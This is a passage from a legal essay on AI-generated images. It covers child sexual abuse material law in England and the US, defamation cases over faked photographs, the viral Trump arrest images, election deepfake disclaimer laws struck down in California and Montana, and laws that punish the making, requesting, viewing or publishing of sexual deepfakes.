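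An English prosecutor therefore doesn't need to prove that a child existed or that the picture is obscene. The possession offence also doesn't exempt pictures kept at home. Its defences cover people who had a legitimate reason for having the picture, who hadn't seen it and had no cause to suspect that it was indecent, or who were sent it without asking and didn't keep it for an unreasonable time. Anderegg's fourth charge would have had a much better chance of surviving in England.

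English courts have also stretched the idea of making. In *R v Bowden*, the Court of Appeal held that a man who downloaded an indecent photograph had "made" one, because the download created a new file on his computer. *The Conflation of Images* compares two imaginary offenders, Karl, who downloads a photograph, and Lee, who asks somebody to post him the same one. Karl has made an indecent photograph and Lee has only possessed it, although both are equally distant from the abuse. Sentencing guidelines now treat downloading as possession, but someone charged with making still can't use the defences available to Lee. English law can therefore count copying a file as making, whereas the US Supreme Court in *Ferber* was concerned with making because it involved abusing a child.

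The bill that became the Crime and Policing Act 2026 included an offence of making, adapting, possessing or supplying an image generator designed to produce CSAM. This would let the police act before any picture exists.

The case for a rule based on content is unusually strong here, and it is the best justification for the English approach. Banning photorealistic sexual images of children prevents almost no harmless use, so the rule can be justified even if the evidence about offenders is uncertain. The same reasoning supports an AI company that refuses every request for such an image.

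### Should the precedents change?

Several American commentators think the Supreme Court should reconsider *Free Speech Coalition*. Wilder (2024), in *Virtual Vice*, called the need to do so urgent. Two writers at the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, responded to the Anderegg decision. Lyons (2026), in *Court Decision Shines Light on AI-Generated Child Pornography*, argued that the 2002 Court could not have imagined AI-generated CSAM at this scale and that its reasoning deserves at least another look. In November, Calvert (2026), in *Modifying an Obscenity Law Exception Is a Must*, urged the Supreme Court to clarify the law on both obscenity and virtual CSAM.

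By July 2026 at least thirty states had amended their laws to cover AI-generated CSAM, according to the National Association of Attorneys General. California's law applies to generated material showing "what appears to be a person under 18 years of age", which is close to the wording the Supreme Court struck down in 2002. Unless courts limit such laws to obscene pictures or to real children, defendants can raise the objection that succeeded then. The US Senate has also passed the ENFORCE Act, which would attach consequences such as sex-offender registration to convictions under the 2003 obscenity law. As of August, the House of Representatives had not acted on it.

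The first argument for keeping the precedents, stressed by FIRE, an American free-speech organisation, is that the 1996 law could have been used to censor material that only seemed to be child pornography. Pfefferkorn adds that prosecutors already have enough tools, since they can charge people with producing obscene pictures of children, distributing them or sending them to a minor. Pfefferkorn warns that if a link to interstate commerce were enough to override *Stanley*, everyone would lose the right to possess obscene material at home, because almost any computer has crossed a border.

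This is persuasive about Anderegg, who faces three other charges. It would be less persuasive about someone found with virtual CSAM at home if nobody could prove who made it or how it got there. Punishing that person would require a reason the Supreme Court hasn't already rejected. The most promising one is based on training data, which the government did not raise in the Anderegg appeal. A prosecutor who could show that the particular generator was trained on photographs of real abuse could argue that its pictures exploit those children again. The argument would fail if the developers had kept such photographs out of the training data.

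## When does a false picture defame someone?

Defamation, the civil wrong of damaging someone's reputation, requires an audience, whereas in England keeping a sexual image of a child can be illegal even if nobody else ever sees it. Someone who sues over a picture must show that it would lower them in other people's eyes, that viewers would take it to refer to them, and that the defendant published it, which means showing it to at least one other person. In 1910 the British judge Lord Loreburn described libel, or defamation in lasting form, as language that "others knowing the circumstances would reasonably think to be defamatory" of the person complaining, a passage the High Court quoted in *O'Shea v. MGN Ltd and others* (2001). For anything published since the start of 2014, English claimants must also show serious harm to their reputation. A publisher who can prove the accusation is true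 has a defence.

A secret deepfake therefore can't defame its subject. The jeering message about the scar picture, however cruel, can't either if only the colleague receives it. But if the sender posts the picture in the office group chat and writes that the colleague had it taken at a modelling job while supposedly off sick, co-workers who believe this will think the colleague lied to their employer. From the picture alone, they would learn only that somebody had had heart surgery, which is nothing to be ashamed of.

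### Madge and Harold

The leading English case on a faked photograph is *Charleston v News Group Newspapers*, which the House of Lords, then the country's highest court, decided in 1995. Anne Charleston and Ian Smith played Madge and Harold Bishop in the Australian soap opera *Neighbours*. The News of the World, a Sunday tabloid, printed a photograph that seemed to show them having sex, under the headline "Strewth! What's Harold up to with our Madge?" In the article, the newspaper explained that the makers of a pornographic computer game had put the actors' faces on other people's bodies without their consent.

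The actors conceded that the publication as a whole did not defame them. As Tan (1995) reports in *Libel cannot be based on just the headlines*, they relied instead on "limited readers", who had looked only at the headlines and photographs and might have thought that the actors had agreed to take part. All five judges rejected the claim.

Lord Bridge based his decision on two principles. The first is that a publication means what an ordinary, reasonable, fair-minded reader would take it to mean, so neither side can call witnesses to say how they understood it. The second is that the court must choose a single meaning and assume that everyone understood it that way, even though actual readers may differ. The court must also read the damaging part together with whatever corrects it, traditionally called "the bane and the antidote". Lord Bridge added that people who look only at headlines and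 photographs are hardly reasonable readers.

Correcting text within an article does not always protect the publisher. In *Charleston and Another v News Group Newspapers Ltd and Another*, a summary on the law site swarb.co.uk, Lord Nicholls warns that people who print defamatory headlines are "playing with fire", because an ordinary reader may not notice correcting words far down the article. 5RB, a London barristers' chambers, concludes in *Charleston & Smith v News Group Newspapers Ltd* that a claim over an altered image is unlikely to succeed if the article, headline or caption makes the alteration clear.

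The same photograph and headline would probably have been defamatory without the article, so the decision counts against the view that the harm lies in the pixels. But the decision concerns only the harm caused by a false belief. The article corrected the belief that the actors had taken part, though their faces still appeared on pornographic bodies in a national newspaper. Of the women who described finding deepfakes of themselves, Amy feared that people might believe the video was real, and a clear label would have helped with that fear. A label would have done little for Tina, who was disgusted to see her face there at all.

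### Readers who stop at the picture

Lord Nicholls admitted that the single-meaning rule offends common sense. A newspaper chooses its headline and picture knowing that some people will read nothing else, so it seems fair to hold it responsible for what they believe. He called the rule "a crude yardstick" but defended it because readers differ enormously in how they read and interpret an article.

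The rule can favour either side. Suppose 1,000 people see a faked photograph and 300 of them never read the explanation underneath. If the court finds the explanation clear enough, the person pictured gets no damages, even for the harm to their reputation among those 300. If the court finds it too well hidden, the publisher pays damages as if the picture had misled all 1,000, although 700 had read the explanation.

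The objection is more serious for pictures than for text, because people take in a photograph faster than they can read an explanation. A publisher can attract readers who only look at the picture, then defend itself by citing a hypothetical reader who finished the article. But if claimants could sue over what careless readers believed, newspapers would risk a lawsuit whenever they illustrated a report about a fake. The rule is a reasonable way to decide who should pay, but a poor measure of how much harm a picture has done.

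In June 2023 the Daily Mail printed two genuine photographs of Dale Vince, a green-energy businessman who had given money to the Labour Party, in an article headlined "Labour repays £100,000 to 'sex harassment' donor". The text made clear that the donor was another man. Vince sued, arguing that some readers had no need to read on because they knew that headlines, photographs and captions in the popular press accurately summarise the article. The High Court struck out his claim in *Dale Vince OBE v Associated Newspapers Limited* (2024). The judge held that this supposed knowledge was only an opinion, and that Vince's own complaint contradicted it, since he accepted that the headline and photographs did not match the story.

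Deciding what counts as the whole publication can also be hard. The judge in Vince's case cited earlier decisions in which courts treated separate articles as one publication if they were closely enough connected. Those courts declined to set a fixed rule on whether an ordinary reader follows a link. A clear correction printed beside a generated picture is therefore much safer for the publisher than one that readers must click to find. Anyone who reposts the picture without the correction makes a new publication.

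### What surrounds an accurate likeness

Context, which made a damaging picture harmless in *Charleston*, can also make a harmless likeness damaging. In 1894 Madame Tussauds, the London waxworks, exhibited a figure of a Mr Monson, whose murder trial in Scotland had ended in a verdict of "not proven", which is an acquittal. According to *Cartoons and the law of libel* (Barnes, 2002), the figure held a gun and stood among notorious people, including a convicted murderer, on the way to the Chamber of Horrors. Two judges ordered the figure removed from display, but the Court of Appeal set aside their orders after hearing new evidence that Monson might have consented.

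The case still established that a waxwork can be a libel. Lord Justice Lopes said that even chalk marks on a wall could be a libel, as Rolph (2006) recounts in *Dirty pictures*. At the trial in 1895, the jury awarded Monson a farthing, a quarter of a penny.

Accounts differ on what Monson objected to. Barnes emphasises the other figures displayed with his. *London Gossip*, a column printed that March in the Star, a New Zealand newspaper, reported that he objected not to those figures but to the label "The Ardlamont Mystery", which implied that his guilt was still in doubt. Nobody claimed Monson's figure was a caricature. On both accounts, the damage came from what the exhibitors had put around an accurate likeness.

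Some pictures damage a person's reputation only among viewers who know a particular fact. Barnes describes an advertisement by the chocolate maker J. S. Fry that showed a caricature of Cyril Tolley, a famous amateur golfer, with a packet of its chocolate. Tolley did not object to how he looked. But golfers testified that an amateur who agreed to appear in advertising might have to resign from any reputable club, so people who knew this would think he had betrayed his amateur status. The House of Lords upheld the finding of libel, though it considered the jury's £1,000 award excessive. A generated picture of a real doctor holding a bottle of vitamins could be defamatory in the same way if the doctor's profession forbade endorsements.

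### An unlucky photograph

The Tolley advertisement led some viewers to believe something false. In *Burton v. Crowell Pub. Co.* (1936), the Second Circuit, an American federal appeals court, held that a picture could be libellous even though nobody believed anything false because of it. Crawford Burton, a stockbroker and amateur steeplechase jockey, had posed for a Camel cigarette advertisement. One photograph showed him carrying his saddle, with a white strap hanging so that it looked like part of his body. The slogan "Get a lift with a Camel" made the effect worse.

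Judge Learned Hand wrote that nobody could be "fatuous enough to believe" that Burton was deformed or had exposed himself. Everyone would see that the camera had produced an illusion. But the picture still made Burton ridiculous, and Hand thought the obvious mistake only added to the amusement.

The publisher argued that a libel must be something that can be true or false. Hand replied that this got the law backwards. Defamation law protects people against contempt and ridicule, and truth is a defence because society values truth more than reputation. When a picture asserts nothing, the publisher cannot plead truth, so it has no excuse for the ridicule the picture caused. The court sent the case back for trial.

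Time's *Camel Jockey* reports that brokers at the New York Stock Exchange waved copies of the magazine with the picture and jeered so much that he couldn't execute orders, and he stayed at home for days. He had asked for $75,000, and the jury gave him $2,500.

*Burton* supports the pixel view better than the other cases do, because the ridicule came from where a strap happened to fall. A printed explanation of the kind that saved the News of the World would not have helped, since everybody already understood the mistake. But the same strap on an anonymous model would have hurt nobody's reputation, and Burton would have had no complaint if the photograph had stayed in the photographer's files.

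The plaintiff would probably not win today. In *Milkovich v. Lorain Journal Co.* (1990), the US Supreme Court explained that the First Amendment protects statements that nobody could reasonably interpret as stating actual facts about a person. Hand himself said that the photograph stated no facts about the plaintiff.

Hand's reasoning about consent may prove more durable. Burton had agreed to pose and been paid, but the court held that he had not agreed to this photograph, because he had no reason to expect the distortion and nobody had shown him the result. Advertisers who generate new pictures of people they have hired face the same difficulty. Law360's *Influencer Says Underwear Co. Posted Lewd Deepfake* reports a lawsuit by a woman who had agreed to be a brand ambassador for the underwear company EBY. She alleges that the company made a deepfake of her and posted a video in which she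 appeared partly nude. If that is true, her agreement to represent the brand would be a weak defence under Hand's reasoning.

### The wrong woman

Unlike Burton, Kerry O'Shea was not the person in the photograph. In the summer of 2000, the Sunday Mirror ran an advertisement for a pornographic internet service in five consecutive issues, with a picture of a glamour model who had agreed to its use. O'Shea, who was 24 and had no connection to the service, looked so much like the model that some of her relatives and a family friend thought the picture showed her.

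English libel law normally ignores what the publisher intended. In the 1910 case in which Lord Loreburn gave his definition, a newspaper had to compensate a real man named Artemus Jones after using that name for a character it thought was fictional. The High Court accepted that the same principle covered O'Shea, because a reader who knew her could reasonably have concluded that she was the woman in the advertisement. But it rejected her claim, finding that making the publisher liable would disproportionately restrict freedom of expression, which Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects.

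Mr Justice Morland reasoned that a newspaper could in theory have discovered the real Artemus Jones, but could never find out whether a person in a photograph of a riot or a football crowd looked like somebody else. He also noted that lawyers had found only two similar cases worldwide in a century, both unsuccessful, which suggested no pressing need for liability. He thought that if somebody deliberately used a lookalike to damage a person, that person could sue for malicious falsehood, a separate civil wrong.

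A publisher of generated pictures can also create a likeness by accident. Suppose a charity illustrates a leaflet about alcohol dependence with a generated man who happens to look like a local surgeon. *O'Shea* suggests that the surgeon has no claim. But part of Morland's reasoning is less persuasive here, because the charity could generate a different man in seconds, whereas a newspaper can't replace the faces in a genuine photograph of a riot. The resemblance also may not be pure chance if the model's training data included photographs of the surgeon.

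The charity still has no practical way to compare a face with those of everyone alive, so making it pay for a resemblance it neither wanted nor noticed would be harsh. Its position would be much weaker if it had kept using the picture after the surgeon complained. A user who had described the surgeon in the prompt to get a good likeness would be close to Morland's example of someone who deliberately uses a lookalike.

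### A parody that nobody believes

In England, joking is not in itself a defence. Barnes quotes an Irish judge who said in 1831 that a man who conveys a serious accusation in jest "jests at his peril". But Barnes suggests that cartoonists rarely face libel suits because most people don't take a cartoon at face value.

American satirists have firmer protection, largely because of *Hustler Magazine v. Falwell* (1988). In November 1983 the pornographic magazine Hustler parodied a series of Campari advertisements in which celebrities described their "first time" drinking the liqueur. The parody used the name and picture of Jerry Falwell, a well-known minister and political commentator, and an invented interview in which he recalled drunken incest with his mother in an outhouse. Small print at the bottom labeled it a parody not to be taken seriously.

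The jury rejected Falwell's libel claim because nobody could reasonably understand the parody "as describing actual facts" about him, but it awarded him $200,000 for emotional distress. The US Supreme Court voted 8–0 to overturn the award. It held that public figures cannot recover damages for distress caused by such a parody unless it contains a false statement of fact that the publisher knew to be false or published with reckless disregard for the truth.

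Falwell argued that Hustler had intended to hurt him and that the parody was outrageous. The Court answered that political cartoonists often intend to hurt, and that juries allowed to punish outrageousness could punish whatever they disliked. It cited Thomas Nast's attacks on the corrupt New York politician William "Boss" Tweed, and said American political debate would have been much poorer without such cartoons. The Court's rule for distress claims concerns public figures and officials, so it would not automatically protect someone who mocked an unknown office worker.

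Parody's protection depends on the audience recognising that it asserts no facts. If readers could reasonably have believed the outhouse story, Falwell could have won his libel claim by proving that Hustler knew it was false. That would not have been difficult, because Hustler had invented the story.

### When satire looks like a photograph

In Hustler v. Falwell, the Supreme Court observed that cartoonists had used Franklin Roosevelt's jutting jaw and cigarette holder to an effect that no photographer could have achieved. Viewers can also tell from exaggeration that they aren't looking at a record of an event, and a photorealistic generated picture lacks this signal. But realism alone doesn't turn satire into an assertion of fact. The parody of Falwell included his picture, and readers could still tell that it was a joke from the absurd story and the imitation of a familiar advertisement.

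Suppose the cartoonist who used the scar picture now generates two photorealistic images of the same health minister, both meant as jokes about health policy. One shows the minister performing heart surgery with a chainsaw, and the other shows the minister taking an envelope of banknotes from a drug company's representative. Almost nobody would believe the chainsaw picture, wherever they saw it. The envelope picture looks like evidence of a bribe, so it would need words or a setting that made the joke obvious.

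A drawing of the envelope would be safer, but not completely safe. Barnes mentions a 1975 Malaysian case where a court barred two newspapers from publishing caricatures that suggested a senator had unlawfully enriched himself. One showed him as a horse with banknotes sticking out of its hip pocket. Readers could still take the accusation seriously, even though they didn't take the image literally.

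For the same reason, labelling a picture "AI-generated" isn't always enough. Viewers learn from the label that no camera recorded the scene, but they may still think the picture illustrates something that happened. Even with the label, a reader could take the envelope picture as a reconstruction of a real bribe. In *Charleston*, by contrast, the newspaper directly contradicted the damaging accusation by explaining that the actors took no part.

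As people become used to generated pictures, courts may decide that an ordinary viewer no longer trusts an unexplained photograph of a politician taking money. The same image could then be defamatory in one decade but not in a later one. This would protect satirists, but the victim of a convincing fake could lose because the ordinary viewer would have doubted it. Under the single-meaning rule, the court would disregard the people who believed it.

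### AI defamation cases in 2026

Several disputes about defamation by AI concern text. In July 2026 Google failed to end a suit by the conservative activist Robby Starbuck over false statements made by its AI, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026). The ruling lets the case continue but doesn't establish that Google defamed him. MediaPost's *Google Challenges Court Ruling Of False AI-Generated Claims* (2026) reports that a German court held Google liable for false claims in the AI-written summaries above its search results, and that Google is contesting the decision.

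These cases are an imperfect guide to generated pictures. Someone who asks a search engine about a stranger may believe a false answer, so the company's output can damage the stranger's reputation as soon as it appears. But someone who asks a generator for a picture of a minister taking a bribe knows the scene is invented. The picture usually damages the minister's reputation only when the user shows it to people who don't know that, so the user is the more obvious defendant. An exception would be a chatbot that added a false picture to an answer when the user hadn't asked for one.

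Courts are also considering the responsibility of users of these systems. China Daily's *Court holds users liable for generated content online* (2026) reports a Chinese ruling against users, and Satterfield's *When AI defames, is a human to blame?* (2026) covers a University of Tennessee coach's defamation case over AI-generated content. In England, a user who published a fake of a named person could not escape liability by showing that the prompt was innocent, because the publisher's intention is irrelevant. In the United States, a minister suing for libel would have to prove that the user knew the picture was false, and a prompt asking for an invented bribe would be strong evidence of that.

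## What happens when a picture is separated from its caption or label?

The actors in *Charleston* lost their case because the newspaper explained the faked photograph in the accompanying article. Online, people can copy a picture in seconds without the explanation. If harm depends on use, a harmless picture can then become harmful without any change to its pixels.

### A joke that became news

In March 2023 Donald Trump said on his social network that he expected to be arrested the following Tuesday. Eliot Higgins, the founder of the investigative group Bellingcat, typed prompts such as "Donald Trump falling down while being arrested" into the image generator Midjourney and posted the results on Twitter. "I was just mucking about," he said in a Washington Post story that the Press Herald reprinted. He thought perhaps five people would share the pictures, but two days later his posts had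 nearly 5 million views.

Higgins captioned his pictures "Making pictures of Trump getting arrested while waiting for Trump's arrest", and according to Hyperallergic he later explained that he had used Midjourney. But these words were in his posts, not on the pictures, and other people soon shared the pictures without them. One Facebook user wrote that Trump had been "arrested and escorted to federal prison". The Indian news site The Quint found a post that placed the arrest in Washington. Thompson (2023) explains in the fact check *Images Of Trump Arrest Are NOT Real Photos But AI-Generated Images* that Trump had not been arrested or even indicted when the pictures appeared.

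In *That photo of Trump being tackled by police isn't what you think*, Lajka and Marcelo (2023) report that an Instagram post presenting the pictures as genuine received more than 79,000 likes. Some people may have liked the picture without believing it, so the likes don't show how many were fooled. The 5 million views are an even worse measure of deception, because they were views of Higgins's own posts.

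The episode is a real example of the test that the leaflet and the jeering message illustrated. The prompt, the maker and the pixels were the same on Twitter and on Facebook, but only the Facebook post presented the arrest as real. Someone who found a copy without its caption could also have believed it and passed it on in good faith, misleading others as effectively as a liar would.

The pixels still mattered, because a crude drawing of the arrest would have fooled hardly anyone. They also contained clues that the scene was fake. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023) quotes Higgins telling the Associated Press he had assumed people would realise that Trump "has two legs, not three". Viewers who noticed the extra leg didn't need a caption to tell them the picture was fake. Better generators make fewer such mistakes, so viewers now depend more on the words around a picture.

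Corrections reached only some copies. Twitter users attached notes to some of the tweets, and one post from an account with more than 3,000 followers carried the warning "Missing Context". The Facebook post about federal prison had no warning, although its author had three times as many followers. Higgins told Quartz that fact-checking "takes a lot more time than a retweet".

Midjourney locked Higgins out of its service without telling him which rule he had broken. The lockout may have discouraged him from making more pictures, but it did not affect the copies already in circulation, and the company had no control over the people who presented them as news.

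A picture can quickly lose its caption even if most people who share it keep the caption. Suppose four out of five reposts preserve it and nobody restores it once it is gone. After five reposts in a row, only about a third of the copies would still have it (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33).

### Real photographs, false captions

A real picture can also mislead people when it is separated from its caption or label. In *AMMeBa* (Dufour, Pathak and colleagues, 2024), a two-year study led by Google researchers, 83 people classified the claims in 135,838 fact checks, most of them published after 2016. In recent years, about 80 percent of the claims depended on a picture, video or sound recording.

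The study divides misleading pictures into three overlapping groups. In a content manipulation, somebody has altered or generated the pixels. In a context manipulation, somebody makes a false claim about what a picture shows, or when or where it originated, often without altering the picture. In the third group, the picture merely carries a written claim and could show anything. One context manipulation presented a picture of Singapore's Marina Bay Sands resort as a hotel in Nakuru, Kenya. Another used a photograph of a petrol station's price display in testing mode as evidence of actual prices.

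Context manipulations were the most common group throughout the period for which there was enough data. Content manipulations, which include every AI-generated picture, were the least common. AI-generated pictures made up a tiny share of content manipulations until early 2023, then increased quickly. By November, when the study ended, they were nearly as common as ordinary photo edits, but context manipulations were still more common.

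The comparison has weaknesses. Fact checkers choose which claims to investigate, and their interest in AI changed during the study. Many organisations checked the same AI-generated picture of Pope Francis in a white puffer jacket after it went viral in March 2023. Dufour and colleagues reduced this problem by counting duplicates only once. But they may have missed some AI-generated pictures, because their raters recorded a picture as AI-generated only if the fact check identified it as such. Miscaptioned photographs are also easier to expose than wholly generated pictures, because they have an original that a reverse image search can find.

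The data are also three years old. Generated pictures probably make up a larger share now that so many people use image generators, and they may even outnumber miscaptioned ones. That wouldn't change what the older cases show about where the harm lies. Even a perfect detector of AI generation and editing would find nothing wrong with an authentic photograph of a celebration captioned as a riot, because the deception lies in the mismatch between the picture and its caption.

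In most of the context manipulations, the false claim was written on the picture itself, so the pixels contained the whole deceptive message. Software that reads text could extract the claim, but recognizing it as false would still require knowledge of the facts. A claim written on the picture is also harder to lose, because anyone who reposts the file reposts the claim. Honest people could write warnings on pictures for the same reason.

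### What a warning can repair

Whether a label helps depends on what kind of harm the picture does. Kugler and Pace, in research summarised by Brigham and colleagues, found that labelling a deepfake video as fake reduced the harm people saw in non-sexual videos but not in sexual ones. The people they asked strongly favoured making both kinds a crime.

The natural explanation is that a label removes harm only if the harm depends on a false belief. Most of the damage from a fake video of a politician accepting a bribe comes from viewers who believe it. But viewers who know that a nude video of a private person is fake can still enjoy it, mock the person or send it to others. That is also why a label would have eased Amy's fear but not Tina's disgust.

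A label doesn't reduce humiliation, which is usually a harm of use. Nor does it address the wrong that Kirkpatrick describes, of using someone's face without permission, which is a harm in the making. The harm that remains after labelling is therefore not necessarily in the pixels. Kugler and Pace's result counts against deception as the main explanation of what is wrong with sexual deepfakes, but it doesn't show which of the other explanations is right. It may also understate the effect of labels. If people already rate a sexual deepfake near the top of the scale, a modest improvement might not show up.

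Chandra expects labels showing a picture's origin to be less useful against sexual deepfakes, because victims need legal remedies against the people who make and distribute the pictures, not just proof that the pictures are fake. Such proof can still protect victims from the further harm of people believing they posed for the picture.

A study of perceived harm also can't measure whether a picture continues to influence people who know it is fake, though there are reasons to suspect that it can. Dufour and colleagues cite earlier research in which pictures changed how accurate people thought a claim was, and deepfakes altered their memories of events. Shirin Anlen of Witness, a human rights organisation that works with visual evidence, told Lajka and Marcelo that "once you see something, you cannot unsee it". If she is right, a viewer could accept that Higgins's pictures were fake and still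 find it easier to think of Trump as a criminal.

If a labelled picture still changed a viewer's opinion of the person in it, the line between deception and depiction would be less clear, because the viewer would have no false belief about the picture. Political cartoonists try to change opinions in this way, and few people think they should need permission. So a labelled picture's influence isn't enough to show that it wrongs anyone. It matters more whether the influence comes from an argument or a joke, or from a false impression that stays with the viewer despite the label.

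### California and the Harris parody

Several American states have tried to make sure viewers see a warning by requiring one on election deepfakes. The best-known opponent of these requirements is Christopher Kohls, who makes satirical videos under the name Mr Reagan. In July 2024 he posted a mock campaign advertisement, labelled as a parody, in which an AI imitation of Kamala Harris's voice called her "the ultimate diversity hire". California's governor, Gavin Newsom, denounced the video and in September signed two laws on election deepfakes. Kohls sued the same day, according to Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024), a page by his lawyers.

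The first law, AB 2839, prohibited digitally created or altered content that a reasonable person would mistake for an authentic record and that was reasonably likely to harm a candidate's reputation or electoral prospects, or to undermine confidence in the result. Ballotpedia's *AI deepfake policy in California* says that the law applied for 120 days before an election and in some cases for 60 days afterwards, and only to people who distributed the material knowingly and with malice, as the law defined it. Satirists could publish such material if they added a disclaimer that it had been manipulated for satire or parody.

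California had a serious case for its law. Before the New Hampshire primary in 2024, voters received calls in which a voice that sounded like President Biden's urged them not to vote. The state's expert said that deepfakes can confuse people so much that they don't vote, and that political deepfakes are "sticky" and spread too quickly for governments to counter. California also argued that the law applied only to content that purports to record real events, and that a disclaimer merely gives voters information, much as disclosing who pays for a campaign does.

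The satirists first argued that the disclaimer ruined their work. At the size the law required, it would often have filled the whole screen. They also said the law was too vague for them to know what they could publish. Even California had trouble applying it to Kohls. It told the court that a voter could have thought the Harris video was real, but later argued that his videos were parody and so fell outside the law's definition of deceptive material.

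In August 2025 Judge John Mendez struck the law down in *Kohls v. Bonta* (2025). He agreed that California had a compelling interest in protecting elections, but the state had to show that it had chosen the least restrictive way to protect them. He wrote that a compulsory disclaimer on parody "would kill the joke". The law punished deceptive content that hurt a candidate but not deceptive content that helped one. Anyone who received a prohibited picture could sue, even if it had not harmed them, and could sue people who had only republished it.

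He suggested that California could instead target false statements about when, where or how to vote, or lies that actually intimidate voters or interfere with voting. It could also rely on defamation law, public education and fact-checking, including crowdsourced notes on social media. Targeting false statements about voting procedures is a good idea, because a generated picture of a closed polling station can keep someone from voting, and satirists rarely need to make a believable one.

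The Trump pictures make it harder to share the judge's confidence in fact-checking, because some copies carried a correction and the Facebook post about federal prison did not. But one famous failure doesn't show how well corrections work in general. The state had to prove that the alternatives would fail, and the satirists' expert said that such corrections already worked on a large scale.

The second law, AB 2655, would have made large platforms remove deepfakes of candidates when users reported them near an election. Mendez struck it down too, as Bloomberg Government's *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge* (2025) reports. California appealed in September 2025. The Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute lists no decision from the appeals court, and the arguments it describes concern AB 2655.

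### Montana's altered flyers

Montana's 2025 law was narrower in some ways but met a similar objection. It covered AI-generated advertisements that depicted a candidate or party "with the intent to injure the reputation" of either, or otherwise to deceive a voter. MediaPost's *Montana Deepfake Law Likely Unconstitutional, Judge Rules* (2026) explains that campaigns could not run such advertisements within 60 days of an election without a disclaimer.

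A political committee called Accountability in State Government sent flyers with photographs of candidates altered to include pride flags and preferred pronouns. Three candidates complained, and Montana's election regulator began investigating. The committee and its treasurer, the former legislator Dan Bartel, sued. In August 2026 the regulator said he would dismiss the complaints. The plaintiffs' lawyers announced this in *Montana Election Regulator Concedes HLLI Client's AI Political Mailers Are Protected Satire*.

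On 16 September Judge Susan Watters ruled that the law was probably unconstitutional. According to AI Challenge Watch's *Accountability in State Government v. Knudsen*, she found that protecting elections was a compelling interest, but that the law restricted speech based on content and viewpoint and was not narrow enough. Her order is preliminary and protects only the plaintiffs, so Montana can still try to enforce the law against others. *Federal court blocks Montana's AI campaign ad law* (Lutey, 2026) reports that the order came in time for the advertisements Bartel and the committee planned for the November election.

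The flyers show why legislators want disclaimers and why satirists resist them. A voter who recognises the flag as an addition sees a jibe about the candidate's politics, but one who doesn't may think the candidate posed with it. A disclaimer would help the second voter but tell the first what they already knew. It would also be speech drafted by the government, which the plaintiffs objected to.

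Other states' laws have had mixed results. On 30 January 2026, a federal judge held Hawaii's disclaimer law unconstitutional in a lawsuit by the satirical website Babylon Bee, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Hawaii Deceptive Election-Related Deepfake Disclaimer Requirement Struck Down* (2026). Minnesota can still enforce its 2023 ban on spreading certain deepfakes without the depicted person's consent in the 90 days before an election. Kohls and a state legislator, Mary Franson, are challenging the ban. In February an appeals court refused to suspend it during the lawsuit, but Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit* (2026) reports that this was because Franson had waited 16 months to ask, so the ruling doesn't show that the ban is constitutional.

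### A lighter duty for satire

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, also relies on disclosure, but it has looser rules for art and satire. Anyone who uses AI professionally to make a deepfake must disclose that it is artificial. If the deepfake is part of an evidently artistic, creative, satirical or fictional work, they can do so in a way that doesn't spoil the work. The cartoonist who generated the minister with the chainsaw could probably mention AI in small print beside the picture instead of putting a warning across it.

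Small print beside a picture interferes with the joke less than California's rule did, but it is easily lost when somebody copies the picture. A notice across the minister's face would survive most reposts but spoil the cartoon. An invisible watermark avoids both problems, but it helps viewers only if the platform where they see the picture checks for it and tells them.

The word "evidently" also means that the lighter duty applies most clearly to pictures that least need a warning, such as the chainsaw picture, which hardly anyone needs to be told is a joke. The envelope picture is harder to classify, because the cartoonist's regular readers may see it as satire while strangers take it as evidence. A regulator would have to decide which audience counts, and the picture may reach the strangers only after someone else reposts it. If that person is a private individual posting for fun, the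 Act's disclosure duty doesn't apply to them.

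## Which step do laws on sexual deepfakes punish?

Labeling a sexual deepfake as fake does little for the person in it, so legislators have relied mainly on punishment and removal. They disagree about whom to punish. Depending on the jurisdiction, laws now target the company that supplies the software, the user who asks for the picture, the person who publishes it, or the people who watch it or keep copies.

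The choice became urgent in early 2026 because of Grok, a chatbot and image generator made by Elon Musk's company xAI. Musk's social network, X, had given users a new feature for editing pictures with Grok. They made about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including 23,000 that appeared to show children, according to an estimate quoted in *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2026). The British communications regulator, Ofcom, opened a formal investigation, according to the solicitor Helen Holder. *xAI sues Minnesota over law banning AI ‘nudification’ tech* (Levy and Ortutay, 2026) reports that in January xAI said it had taken technical measures to stop the Grok account from editing images of real people in bikinis, underwear and other revealing clothing.

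Four laws show the range of choices:

- the U.S. Congress's *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025)
- section 138 of Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, in the part headed *Other provision about use of, or access to, data*
- a 2024 amendment to South Korea's law on sexual crimes
- a Minnesota law on "nudification" technology, the Minnesota Legislature's *CHAPTER 72--H.F.No. 1606*, usually called HF 1606

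| Law | Who faces a penalty | For what | Does the subject's consent excuse it? | Highest penalty if the subject is an adult |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take It Down Act | The publisher | Publishing a realistic intimate fake online | Yes | 2 years in prison |
| Section 138, creating | The maker | Making one, even in secret | Yes | 6 months in prison |
| Section 138, requesting | The person who asks | Requesting one, even if nobody makes it | Yes | 6 months in prison |
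| South Korea's amendment | The viewer or keeper | Possessing, buying, storing or watching one | Yes | 3 years in prison or a fine of 30 million won |
| HF 1606 | The owner of the software | Letting a user make one | No | A civil penalty of $500,000 for each use |

### Publishing

The Take It Down Act makes it a crime to use an online service to knowingly publish a "digital forgery" of an identifiable person. A digital forgery is an intimate picture, made or altered with software, that a reasonable person viewing it as a whole could not tell from an authentic picture of that person. Federal law defines "intimate" narrowly, as showing sexual acts or a few uncovered body parts, so the offence would not cover a picture that Grok altered to show a woman in a bikini.

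An obvious cartoon isn't a digital forgery, but a labelled deepfake is harder to classify. A defendant could argue that nobody would think the picture authentic when viewed as a whole, because it includes a large "AI-generated" notice. But Kugler and Pace found that labels did not reduce the harm people saw in sexual deepfakes, so a test of authenticity is poorly suited to this kind of harm.

When the person shown is an adult, prosecutors must also prove four things:

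1. The person did not consent to publication.
2. The person had not voluntarily exposed what the picture shows in a public or commercial setting.
3. What the picture shows is not a matter of public concern.
4. The publisher intended to cause harm, or publication did cause harm, which can be psychological, financial or reputational.

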